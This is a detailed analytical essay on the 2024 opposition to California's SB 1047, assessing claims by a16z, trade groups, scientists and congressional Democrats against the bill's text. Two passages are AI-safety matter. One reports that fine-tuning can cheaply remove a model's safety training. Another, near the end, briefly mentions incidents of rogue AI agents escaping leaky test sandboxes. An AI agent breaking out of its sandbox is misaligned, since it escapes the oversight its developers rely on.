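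The open-source claim has a similar history. Read literally, the Senate's version required a developer to be able to stop every copy in the possession of "a person", which could mean anybody. The June text limited this to copies held by the developer or a cloud operator, and it excepted openly licensed models, as MultiState noted at the time. So Y Combinator was out of date about the shutdown duty. Wiener's reply that the bill had never required developers to control copies that had left their hands is hard to square with the May wording. (Whether the safety tests would have discouraged open releases is a separate question, which the shutdown clause does not settle.)

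Y Combinator wrote that the bill would not burden companies outside California, which would give companies in the state a reason to leave. This was wrong, because the bill's definition of a developer did not depend on location. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, but that wording was not in the bill either.

Wiener also made a mistake, understating the state's powers in his letter to the firms. He wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer had neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". But the bill at the time allowed fines for violations that had hurt nobody, and court orders when a threat was imminent.

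### The seven objections of 2 August

Jaikumar Ramaswamy, chief legal officer of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), signed the firm's reply (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). In it, the firm dropped the cruder claims about jail and made seven objections to the bill, along with a constitutional argument.

The firm argued that the $100 million threshold did not protect startups, because several companies in its portfolio had raised more than that to train their models. It was right that the bill had no exemption for startups as such, and the Los Angeles Times (2024) was still describing OpenAI and Anthropic as startups that month. But the threshold applied to the cost of computing for a single model, not to all the money a company had raised.

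The firm then claimed that at least three models already exceeded the threshold, including Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1. But it had used the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations instead of the 10^26 threshold for new models, which Wiener said no public model had reached. The firm's comparison with old export controls on supercomputers, which today's smartphones would break, is also flawed because those controls limited how fast a machine could calculate, whereas SB 1047 counted the total operations in a training run. At the speed a16z gave for an iPhone 14, the phone would need about 200,000 years to reach 10^26 operations.

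a16z had a stronger case on fine-tuning. The bill then set no minimum cost for it, and from 2027 a state agency could have lowered the computing threshold. But a16z also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) rightly objected that this misread the definition of a developer, since someone who made small changes had no duties. The August amendments fixed the real problem by adding a permanent $10 million floor for fine-tuning, and left the $100 million threshold unchanged.

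On criminal penalties, a16z now accepted that perjury requires a knowing falsehood, but it worried that executives would have to swear to guesses about how likely and how bad a catastrophe might be. It argued that lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the documents useless. The firm cited research on financial reporting which found that, past a certain point, more disclosure led analysts to make worse decisions. The August amendments removed the perjury penalty but kept the duty to assess the harms, so companies might still have padded their statements to protect themselves.

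**Civil liability.** Wiener had argued that anyone harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer under tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) replied that contracts usually limit such claims when the loss is purely economic. Such limits would do little to protect a developer after a disaster, since most of the dead and injured would never have signed a contract with it. But a16z was right that the bill created new liability, because it let the state penalise a company for neglecting duties that tort law does not spell out, such as hiring an auditor.

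The amendments partly addressed this objection. Fines now required harm or an imminent threat, and the list of remedies no longer included deleting a model. The firm had also feared that competitors could obtain confidential protocols through public records requests, and the final text exempted protocols and audit reports from them. But between June and the final version, lawmakers also moved the start of compulsory audits from 2028 to 2026, which increased the burden.

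California ranked ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023, and a16z warned that SB 1047 would drive more of them away. The firm pointed out that Tesla and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (which it called HP) had moved their headquarters to Texas, and that Apple and Meta were withholding some AI products from the European Union because of its rules. Wiener replied that he had heard such warnings before California passed its privacy law, and that San Francisco had quickly come "roaring back" from talk of its decline.

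None of a16z's examples shows the effect of a law like SB 1047. The ranking and the moves came before the bill, and keeping a product out of Europe does not involve moving researchers. In Apple's case, the obstacle was a competition law for large platforms. The August amendments reduced the penalties for accidental violations but did not resolve this objection, because it was a prediction about how companies would respond to the remaining duties.

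Opponents also objected that the bill was vague. It defined artificial intelligence with words like "outputs" and "environments" that it left undefined, and it explained "reasonable assurance" only by saying what it was not. Y Combinator even suggested that courts might apply the bill to Google's search algorithm. That was far-fetched, since an ordinary program would still have to meet both the computing and the cost thresholds. The complaint about "reasonable assurance" was fair, but the August switch to "reasonable care" partly addressed it, since courts have interpreted that phrase for centuries. Lawmakers did not change the definition of AI or say how much risk was "unreasonable".

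The bill's shutdown duty had a real flaw, which a16z had found. On 20 June lawmakers rewrote the definition of a full shutdown to cover "a covered model" and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Only the second phrase mentioned control, so the firm concluded that a developer had to be able to stop the original model wherever it was. Brookings found the wording ambiguous because unmodified copies counted as derivatives, which would put downloaded copies outside the duty. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had said in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that the duty covered only models that developers controlled. The June rewrite made this less clear than before, though Wiener thought the recent amendments had made it "crystal clear".

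Lovely called the shutdown claim the campaign's other main falsehood. That is too harsh, because the text in print on 2 August was ambiguous. The August amendments fixed this by adding "controlled by a developer" to the first phrase as well. The firm had also compared kill switches to encryption backdoors, which hackers could exploit. The amendments did not address this objection, but the committee's staff had already explained that a developer could build the shutdown into the machines running a model instead of the model itself.

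Wiener had presented an advisory committee on open-source AI as a benefit to open developers. The firm saw it as a threat, because the committee could issue guidelines for open models only, and courts might treat those guidelines as a test of what was reasonable. It added that the promised tax credits would need a separate law. The August amendments abolished the division that the committee was supposed to advise, but they left the core of the firm's objection unresolved, because a company releasing an open model would still have had to consider what strangers might do to it.

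In his article, Lovely accuses a16z of outright lies. He also cites the firm's November 2023 claim to President Biden that the "black box" nature of AI models had been "resolved", which one of its partners later retracted. The firm did not respond to his request for comment. Its record of accuracy on SB 1047 is poor, especially in June, but careless reading of a bill that kept changing explains some of the errors about as well as dishonesty does. Lovely named Timothy Lee and Dean Ball as critics of the bill who he thought had argued in good faith.

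### The constitutional argument

The US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. From this, courts have inferred a doctrine called the "dormant Commerce Clause", which lets them strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs its local benefits. The firm called SB 1047's burdens tremendous and its benefits to California "essentially nil".

A judge would have had to share a16z's view of the risk of catastrophe to accept its claim that the bill had no benefits. The bill had some benefit if it made a mass-casualty attack even slightly less likely. The firm relied on *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 Supreme Court case in which most of the justices endorsed weighing a state law's burdens against its benefits. But California won that case and kept its ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other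 states raised most of the pigs. SB 1047 was more vulnerable to a legal challenge than the pork law in one way, because it regulated how companies made a product and not only what they sold in California.

The firm also objected that the bill required no connection between a developer and the state. Courts presume that a state's laws stop at its borders, so a16z concluded that developers could avoid the law by moving. This is in tension with the first argument, since a law that companies can avoid by leaving California burdens the other 49 states less. The August amendments resolved neither objection, and after the veto no court had to rule on them.

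### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends the rules meant to control it to its own advantage. Midha called SB 1047 "blatant regulatory capture" because large companies, unlike small ones, could use their lawyers and lobbyists to shape its definitions. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, agreed that the bill would entrench the biggest developers. The group complained in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that new models faced stricter rules than "derivative" ones built on existing models. This complaint had some merit in early June, when a developer could have copied its own model and claimed that the copy was an exempt derivative. The Assembly committee closed that loophole the same month.

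Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, which suggests that the largest companies had not designed it to hold back their rivals. In a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, Rob Sherman, a vice president at Meta, told lawmakers that it would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses". The text of 5 June, already published when Midha spoke, also required developers who sold access to covered models to publish uniform prices and banned them from pricing anticompetitively, which incumbents writing their own rules would be unlikely to request.

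A law can still help big companies that dislike it. Audits and paperwork cost roughly the same whether a model costs $110 million or $1 billion to train, so they would have been a greater burden on a new competitor that had just crossed the threshold. Startups could also have suffered indirectly if Meta had stopped releasing the free models they build on. But companies below the threshold would have avoided the costs imposed on their larger rivals, which weakens the claim that the bill protected incumbents. The investors' argument was stronger for the few startups ambitious enough to train a covered model.

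### Trade associations and free-market groups

By June, 19 organisations had registered their opposition with the Assembly committee, and two more opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. The opponents included technology groups such as TechNet, as well as associations for land title companies and petrol stations. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade groups, objected that to qualify for an exemption in the bill, a developer had to decide that a model was safe before training it, when there was nothing to test. The committee accepted this objection in full and removed the exemption.

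In August, after the amendments, eight organisations signed a joint letter asking Newsom to veto the bill (NetChoice, 2024). They included the technology trade associations Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, the free-market R Street Institute and TechFreedom, and two Bay Area business groups. The signers said they came "from across the ideological spectrum". This is good evidence that opposition did not follow party lines, but the signers' interests varied less than their politics. No union or consumer organisation signed, and the groups shared a preference for lighter regulation of technology.

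They called the bill's harms "entirely theoretical" and the damage to California's economy "all too real", though nobody had observed that damage either. They also cited research finding that language models cannot learn new skills independently and so pose no existential threat. Even if correct, that finding does not address the concern that a person might use a model to build a weapon. A more practical objection concerned the phrase "average market prices of cloud compute", because large customers negotiate private discounts and nobody knows the average. The bill let developers make a reasonable estimate, but a company close to the $100 million threshold could have had trouble telling whether it was covered.

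The groups acknowledged that supporters had adopted several amendments in good faith. R Street had earlier published a *Coalition letter on California Bill SB 1047* asking Wiener to substantially change or withdraw the bill. After he made substantial changes, R Street still wanted a veto because the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Wiener could not have met that objection without giving up the bill's main idea.

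## Scientists and open-model developers against the bill

Several prominent computer scientists shared R Street's view that the law should punish misuse and not regulate development. They included Andrew Ng, who founded the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, and Jeremy Howard, who runs the research lab Answer.AI and co-wrote an early paper on the training method behind today's language models. Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who were even better known, also held this view. LeCun had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, who both supported the bill.

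The scientists made two arguments that people often confuse. The first was that an AI model is a general tool, so the law should govern how people use it. The second was that companies would stop releasing open-weight models if they were held responsible for what strangers did with them, and that universities would suffer badly. The first argument applies just as much to closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, but an exemption for open models could have satisfied someone who worried only about open release.

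### Motors, pens and lists of numbers

Ng (2024), in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful, and everyone would have to do without blenders. Because nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor, Ng wanted regulators to assess each application and ban some kinds.

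Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, reached the same conclusion from how models work. A model's weights are a long list of numbers, and Meta's Llama 3 runs on under 300 lines of code that mostly multiply and add them. Neither the weights nor the code does anything until somebody connects it to the outside world. Howard distinguished "release", which means giving other people the weights and code, from "deployment", which means running a system that uses them. A company can test a deployed system, have people oversee it and monitor its inputs and outputs, but it cannot do any of this with a list of numbers. He wanted the bill to regulate deployment, including inside a company, but not release. In April, in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), he had already urged that the bill concentrate on risky uses in areas such as healthcare and criminal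 justice.

These analogies fit badly with the harms the bill listed. Neither a motor nor a pen (another of Howard's examples) gives its user expertise in bomb-making or virology, but supporters feared that a model could. Mozilla (2024), in a joint letter with the open-model organisations EleutherAI and Hugging Face, objected that the maker of a word processor cannot guarantee that nobody will type a ransom note on it. SB 1047 would not have required such a guarantee, because it covered only critical harms that a model caused or materially enabled. And whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen depends largely on the model itself, which testers can examine before anyone builds a product on it.

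A law on deployment would also bind a company that runs a public chatbot, but the people supporters worried about most, such as a terrorist running a downloaded copy at home, would ignore it. Howard conceded that such rules can define what is legal but cannot control what people do. He accepted this limit because he thought general-purpose technologies, from the printing press to encryption, had done far more good than harm. The disagreement is therefore more about how bad a model's worst uses could be than about what a model is.

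Researchers from seven University of California campuses, and postdocs and graduate students from Stanford and the University of Southern California, doubted that anyone could measure the danger. In a statement quoted by CalChamber (2024), they criticized the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting" and called the bill's benefits hypothetical. They were right that the science was young, but if the tests are poor, a developer cannot be confident that its model is safe either. The final bill also required developers to take reasonable care rather than to forecast risks correctly.

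### LeCun and the size of the danger

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, focused more on the damage he thought the bill would do than on its clauses. In a post of 12 July, he praised Ng's case and wrote that SB 1047 "would essentially kill open source AI" (Fortune, 2024). He argued that startups and university researchers depended on open models. He expected Meta to survive but young AI companies to fail, and *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) quotes him calling that prospect "pretty apocalyptic".

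Yann LeCun said that regulation of AI research rested on an "illusion of 'existential risks'" promoted by "a handful of delusional think tanks", as quoted in The Stack's *California pushes forward with AI regulations targeting Big Tech*. In September, the day after Hinton endorsed the AI employees' statement, LeCun replied that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. He attributed this to their inexperience, naivety about how hard the next steps would be, and wild overestimates of their employers' lead, according to VentureBeat.

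LeCun's opposition follows quite directly from his view that the chance of a catastrophe is close to zero. If he is right, the bill has almost no benefit, and even a little harm to open research is reason enough to oppose it. LeCun thought the harm would be enormous. Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred has to weigh the bill's benefit against that harm, and could support the bill while agreeing with everything LeCun said about the value of open models.

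But LeCun mostly attacked the fear of human extinction, and the bill covered much smaller harms. A criminal with a capable model could carry out a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage, even if the model had no drive to take over the world. LeCun's September remark is more relevant, because if progress were slow, models would not be much use to criminals either. But it was a forecast, and some of the people he called naive were building these systems.

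### Li's article, point by point

Li (2024), co-director of Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute, made the most influential version of the case about open models in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, published in Fortune on 6 August, nine days before the main amendments. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who is often sceptical of AI companies, answered her in an open letter.

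Li first objected that if someone misused a model, the bill would hold the original developer liable as well as the culprit. She wrote that no developer, least of all a "budding" coder, could predict every use. Marcus replied that the bill asked developers only to put reasonable safeguards in place against a few extreme harms, not to predict every use. Lessig (2024), in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, made a similar point about the amended text, under which a developer was liable for someone else's misuse only if the developer had also been careless. Li therefore overstated the duty, and budding coders would not have spent the tens of millions of dollars needed to count as developers under the bill. She was right, though, that a careless developer could have had to pay for harm that somebody else intended.

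Li's second complaint was the "kill switch". She argued that programmers would write less code and collaborate less if they feared that models they had downloaded and built on might disappear. Marcus read the shutdown duty as ending once a model had left its developer's control. The bill's text that week was ambiguous, so Li's reading was defensible, but the August amendments limited the duty to models the developer controls. Wiener told Lawfare that he had made significant changes in response to the open-source community, and this limit was one of the clearest.

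Lessig also argued that the shutdown duty would help open models, and compared it to circuit breakers in an electrical grid. A company that builds a product on a dangerous model could be sued if the model does harm, so it should prefer a model that somebody can shut down. This would be a good argument if the duty covered the company's copy, but as Lessig had just correctly explained, it did not cover copies that other people run. A startup that downloaded the weights would have had to build its own shutdown mechanism.

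Li's third point, that the bill would be a "death knell" for academic AI, sounds odd given the $100 million threshold. Bengio and colleagues noted that only the largest startups could afford such costs, and Li admitted that academic models fell below the threshold. She worried that universities might reach it if governments gave them much more money. Even then, it is doubtful that the University of California, a public institution, would have counted as a developer, though Stanford would have. The final text defined a developer as a "person" and listed only individuals and nongovernmental bodies under that term. Li also called for more public investment in AI but did not mention CalCompute, which the Mozilla letter praised.

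The indirect danger to universities was more serious. Academics study large models mostly by downloading ones that companies have paid to develop. Joseph Gonzalez, a Berkeley professor, warned that the bill would kill the development of open models that research depends on, "including work on AI safety". His comment accompanies a letter by Stoica, Gonzalez, Zaharia and colleagues (2024, *Open Letter*) asking Newsom to veto the bill. Researchers who want to know why a model behaves as it does need to examine and alter its weights, and most companies do not let outsiders do that. The bill would not have affected models already released or future ones that cost less than $100 million, so any loss would have started with the next generation, and only if companies like Meta stopped releasing their best models.

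Finally, Li objected, correctly, that the bill did not address bias or deepfakes. Ng likewise wanted a ban on nonconsensual deepfake pornography. Lessig compared Li's objection to rejecting a wildfire bill because it does nothing about floods, and pointed out that California lawmakers had introduced more than 50 AI bills that year, many about the harms Li had in mind.

Marcus also criticised Li for saying she favoured AI governance while proposing nothing to deal with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. That is a fair criticism of her article, in which she offered to help Wiener but proposed no alternative to his bill.

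### Weights that nobody can recall

Opposition continued after the amendments. In a letter on 23 August, a trade coalition that included the technology association CCIA claimed that the bill would prevent the release of large open models (CCIA, 2024). In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, Stanford law professor Mark Lemley thought the changes had reduced the harm to open-source developers but that complying would remain a significant burden. The shutdown question was settled, and safeguards were the remaining problem.

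The final text of SB 1047 required a developer to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the model's derivatives would cause critical harm. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can still watch for suspicious requests, ban users, fix weaknesses or switch the model off after launch. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, so it has to take all its precautions before release.

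The safety training a developer does before release may not last. Ng wrote that there was no known defence against fine-tuning an open model until its safety training is gone. Howard gave the example of Qwen 2, a Chinese model trained to repeat the Communist Party's positions on Taiwan and Xinjiang. Other developers fine-tuned it for about 0.03 per cent of the original training time, and the new version called Taiwan a sovereign state and described the mass detention of Uyghurs. At the same ratio, fine-tuning a $100 million model would cost about $30,000. That is far below the bill's $10 million threshold, so the original developer would have stayed responsible for such copies, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported SB 1047, agreed in his *Guide to SB 1047*.

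Howard concluded that the bill could block every open model at the frontier, since nobody can show that a general-purpose tool will stay safe whatever people do to it. He was writing in June, and his conclusion does not follow from the final text, which prohibited release only if the risk was unreasonable. If a company fine-tuned its own model the way an attacker would and the result was still no real help in making a weapon, it could publish the weights and defend the decision in court. If $30,000 of retraining instead produced a competent assistant for bioterrorists, no known safeguard would hold, and the bill would have kept the weights private, which supporters would say was its purpose. Howard and Ng relied on the fact that anyone can strip out a model's safeguards, but that is also the best reason to be careful about releasing a dangerous one.

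The hard cases are those in between, which the tests do not settle. Most companies with similarly powerful models kept their weights private. An open developer could not monitor users or recall a model, so its plan might easily have looked inferior when a court compared protocols. The bill gave no guidance on safeguards that open release makes impossible. Ng worried in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024) that a jury might decide years later that precautions taken in good faith had not been reasonable. The August amendments removed some of the other provisions he criticized in that letter, such as the threat of perjury, but did not resolve this concern. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote in a comment on the veto letter that companies would protect themselves by copying each other's safety practices, and that better methods would suffer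 as a result.

Two exclusions in the bill would have given open developers some protection. One covered harms that a release did not cause or materially enable. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* (2024) said that judges would often ask whether the attacker could have done the same thing anyway, so a company could have pointed to an equally capable model that was already free to download. That model might well have been Chinese. Howard thought the best Chinese open models were already generally stronger than Llama 3, and he feared that restricting Californian developers would leave Americans dependent on Chinese models. The other exclusion, for publicly available information, would have helped less because it did not apply to information available only from another covered model. The first company to release a new ability would therefore have carried most of the legal risk.

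SB 1047 would not have ended open-weight release, but it would have affected open developers beyond requiring some testing. A company with an expensive model and inconclusive tests could have kept the weights private and been fairly safe legally, or published them and risked a court later ruling against it, with no cap on damages in the bill. Many legal departments would have advised against publishing, even for some harmless models. The effect on open release would have depended on how often tests were inconclusive, which nobody knew in 2024.

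### Employers, investors and later positions

Three weeks before Li's article appeared, SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li reportedly raises $100M for new spatial intelligence startup* (2024) relayed a report that her company, World Labs, had raised about $100 million from investors including a16z, at a valuation of more than $1 billion. Lovely noticed that Fortune had published Li's article without mentioning this. A later Fortune profile, *Fei-Fei Li*, puts the initial funding at $230 million and names a16z as one of three lead investors.

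LeCun worked for Meta, which opposed the bill and released the best-known American open models. He signed the veto letter in his other role, as a professor at New York University. By mid-September the letter had 228 names, a few of them listed twice. The signers included a16z partners, dozens of startup founders, and academics such as Ion Stoica of Berkeley and Surya Ganguli of Stanford. The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta had launched to promote open AI, also asked for a veto because it expected the bill to make startups more reliant on proprietary systems.

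Fortune's readers should have been told that a16z had invested in Li's company, World Labs. Her mistakes about the bill resembled a16z's, and a founder may be slow to question her investor's reading of a bill. But her funding has no bearing on whether developers can protect released weights, and anyone could check her claims about the shutdown duty against the text. The same goes for Hendrycks, who supported the bill and had a stake in an AI safety company. It is also hard to know whether these ties shaped the scientists' views or the reverse, since a16z may have backed Li for her science and LeCun may have joined Meta partly because it let him publish his work.

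LeCun did not change his mind after he left Meta and founded a company called AMI Labs, which is some evidence that his views did not depend on his job at Meta. In October 2026 he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he blamed recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the sealed environments in which companies test them. Even if he is right about the cause, failing to seal a test environment is the kind of carelessness the bill was about.

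Later that month in Seoul, LeCun opposed calls to slow AI development. Park (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, quotes him as saying that current AI only reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. The software exception is a large one for anyone worried about cyberattacks. He also said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, but this offers little protection for open models if Ng is right that users can reverse the fine-tuning. He added that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets. That comparison is awkward for an opponent of safety laws, because regulators must certify jets before they carry passengers.

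The AI Alliance has also kept to its position. In June 2025 it said New York's RAISE Act, another bill on catastrophic AI risk, would likely be a "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in the state (AI Alliance, 2025). New York enacted the law that December and amended it in March 2026 to bring it close to California's SB 53, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

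Some other opponents of SB 1047 later supported milder rules. Decoded's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* reported in 2025 that people who had fought SB 1047 were supporting a later California bill on voluntary testing. Li had written that she was not against AI governance, and after the veto she helped lead the expert group Newsom convened on frontier models.

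## Congressional Democrats against the bill

Within ten days in August 2024, nine members of the House of Representatives came out against SB 1047, taking up many of the scientists' objections. All were California Democrats, like Wiener, and none had a vote on the bill. They were fewer than a quarter of the state's House Democrats, but they included Nancy Pelosi, who had led the party in the House for two decades, and three members who represented parts of Silicon Valley.

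Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, which handles AI legislation, wrote first. In a letter on 7 August, she told Wiener that she rarely gave the state legislature her views and had not expected his bill to move so quickly (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). On 15 August, before the Assembly Appropriations Committee voted, she and seven colleagues (Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa) asked Newsom to veto it. They admitted that it was "somewhat unusual" for them to comment on a state bill, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. Pelosi issued her own statement the next day. On 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo told Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly, that the amendments had not changed their position.

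### Immature science and hypothetical harms

Lofgren thought the science of AI safety was too young to support a law. She wrote that SB 1047 required companies to follow guidance that industry and NIST, the federal agency for technical standards, had not yet produced. She argued that without standard tests, no developer could be confident about whether its model might cause a critical harm.

Wiener answered her four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He pointed to a detailed draft on the misuse of powerful models that NIST had published in July, and added that a legislature that waited for completely clear standards would never pass anything. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi told the House members that the bill did not require developers to follow NIST's guidance.

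Lofgren was right that the guidance was unfinished, and Wiener admitted it. But a company can hire biologists to try to get a weapon recipe out of its model without an official benchmark, and the leading companies had already promised governments to run such tests. The narrower problem was that, without standards, a developer could not easily tell how much testing would satisfy a court.

Lofgren also complained that the bill was "heavily skewed" toward hypothetical existential risks. She wanted lawmakers to deal with harms people could already observe, such as misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs. The eight Democrats made much the same complaint to Newsom.

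Wiener replied that the bill was about new pathogens and attacks on the power grid or the banks, not existential risk, and that national security experts took these threats seriously. One expert who had tested a model intensively said such tools had gone from "absolute crap" to "quite good" within a year. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, expected models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. This testimony and forecasting answered the charge that the worry came from science fiction, but it did not meet Lofgren's demand for demonstrated harm.

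Like Lessig, Wiener answered the complaint about neglected harms by pointing to other bills. He explained that Congress often packs many proposals on one subject into a single bill, while Sacramento usually takes them one at a time. He listed nine other AI bills then before the legislature, on subjects including deepfakes, election ads and discrimination by automated systems, and noted that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 opposed those too. Newsom signed 17 AI bills that year, according to a lawyer quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill*.

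After the amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge". Bengio and Hinton would have agreed, and they saw it as a reason for caution. The two congresswomen also wrote that a 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, had "debunked" claims of emergent abilities in language models. The paper argues that sudden jumps in ability mostly come from how researchers score the tests, and that the same models improve smoothly under other scoring methods. If so, dangerous abilities should be easier to predict, which would make testing for them more practical. The paper's argument is not evidence that such abilities won't arrive.

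### Innovation, and what the members liked

On innovation, the members largely repeated what investors and Li had said about open models and kill switches, and Pelosi referred readers to Li. Lofgren added one useful piece of evidence, a July study of open models by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration. The agency advised the government not to restrict open models for now but to watch for new risks. It was part of the Biden administration, whose own AI order Wiener often cited.

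The eight Democrats also raised privacy, telling Newsom that developers could hardly certify how people would use a model without undermining users' rights. The tension is real, because a company that wants to catch a bioterrorist among its customers has to look at what they type. But the bill required developers to take reasonable care, not to certify outcomes, and the final version let each developer choose its safeguards.

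Like a16z, Lofgren cited Meta's decision to withhold AI products from Europe. Gandhi quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley professor who studies Silicon Valley's economy. She did not expect reasonable rules with a small compliance burden to drive the industry away. Gandhi and Wiener also stressed that a company could not escape the bill by moving its headquarters, but that does not address the fear that companies would withhold their models from Californians.

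Lofgren supported SB 1047's CalCompute cluster and whistleblower protections from the start. On 19 August she and Eshoo said that Wiener had made "great improvements", and they singled out the new duty to publish safety information. They no longer mentioned kill switches, but they still rejected the bill's "underlying construct". A law with only the parts they liked would have looked much like SB 53.

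Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) quotes Pelosi's hope that "small entrepreneurs and academia – not Big Tech" would dominate AI. Lofgren and Eshoo likewise feared that the few large firms the bill covered would gain influence over their regulators, and they wanted ways for small firms to meet the same requirements. This remedy is strange because the bill exempted small firms from those requirements.

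### State or federal law

Lofgren and Eshoo reminded Rivas that they had fought to protect California's privacy laws and its special powers under the Clean Air Act from federal preemption. But they thought the federal interest in frontier AI was so large that a state should defer to Congress. OpenAI opposed the bill on similar grounds.

One argument was that the federal government should control the physical tools needed to make a weapon rather than the models. A would-be bioterrorist needs DNA as well as instructions. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, credits a bill by Eshoo and Senator Ed Markey as the first to propose mandatory screening standards for companies that sell synthetic DNA. Such screening would be valuable with or without SB 1047, but it would do nothing about cyberattacks, which need no special materials.

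Lofgren and Eshoo also told Rivas that "robust controls" already covered many physical threats, but the controls on DNA synthesis had large gaps. The same advocacy group describes recent tests in which several American companies shipped fragments of dangerous viruses to home addresses without asking questions. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still calling on Congress to make screening compulsory. The federal alternative to SB 1047 was sensible, but Congress had not adopted it.

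They also objected that a California law could not stop a developer elsewhere from publishing a dangerous model, which Californians could then download. This is a serious objection to a state law on open models, but SB 1047 also covered developers in other states, and by Newsom's count 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. Developers in China would have been hard to reach, but a federal statute would have had the same problem.

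Lofgren and Eshoo had a stronger argument about diplomacy. Only the federal government can negotiate an international agreement on AI and check that other countries follow it. They also worried about losing the American lead over China. But a state can require safety tests while Washington negotiates, and under the bill's final clause, any conflicting federal law would override it.

Gandhi based his reply on that last point. He wrote that preemption exists so that Congress can override a state law by passing a better one, and that members who thought California was the wrong place to regulate AI should write a federal bill on the same risks. He found it surprising that lawmakers "mired in gridlock" would try to stop a state that was able to pass laws. Wiener made the same case more politely. He wrote that, apart from the TikTok ban, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers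 used floppy disks" and still had no law on data privacy, social media harms or net neutrality.

This was a little unfair to the nine. Democrats had been in the minority in the House since January 2023 and could not pass a bill without Republican votes, and Lofgren had helped write one of the first federal AI laws, the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. But that law supported research and standards and did not bind developers. If her party could not pass binding rules, there was reason to doubt that deferring to Congress would lead to any. Lofgren was optimistic on the day of the veto. The House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) quotes her as saying that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance".

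### Democrats in Sacramento, donors and Pelosi's seat

Most Democrats in the state legislature disagreed with the nine congressional Democrats. The Assembly Appropriations Committee had split along party lines, according to KQED, with Democrats in favour. When the full Assembly passed the bill by 48 to 16, Rivas voted for it, nine days after Lofgren and Eshoo had asked him not to. So did Matt Haney and Phil Ting, who represented Pelosi's city of San Francisco. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists all three among the yes votes. At least two Republicans also voted for the bill.

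Democrats in Sacramento were divided, though. They held more than three-quarters of the Assembly's 80 seats, so at least a dozen of them must have voted no or not voted. San Francisco Mayor London Breed, a longtime ally of Wiener, also said the bill needed more work.

Some supporters thought money explained the split. In The American Prospect, Garrison Lovely added up career contributions to Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna from each member's top 20 contributors. He counted more than $2.7 million from leading AI companies and investors, and another $1.5 million from software companies in trade groups that opposed SB 1047. Google was the largest source, at almost $1 million. He also reported that Lofgren's daughter worked on Google's legal team, and that the letter to Newsom used much of the industry's language.

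The sums are large, but for Lofgren and Eshoo they cover decades, and they include donations from the companies' employees, many of whom presumably lived in these districts. Lovely's finding that the money made up nearly half of the total applies only to the top 20 contributors, not to everything the three raised. His figures also leave out the other five signers. The figures show that these politicians had close ties to the industry, which would be hard for anyone representing Silicon Valley to avoid, but they cannot show that the money changed anyone's position. Critics were still making the complaint in January 2026, when the Revolving Door Project (2026), which tracks corporate influence in government, cited Lofgren's donors in objecting to potential conflicts of interest on House Democrats' new AI commission.

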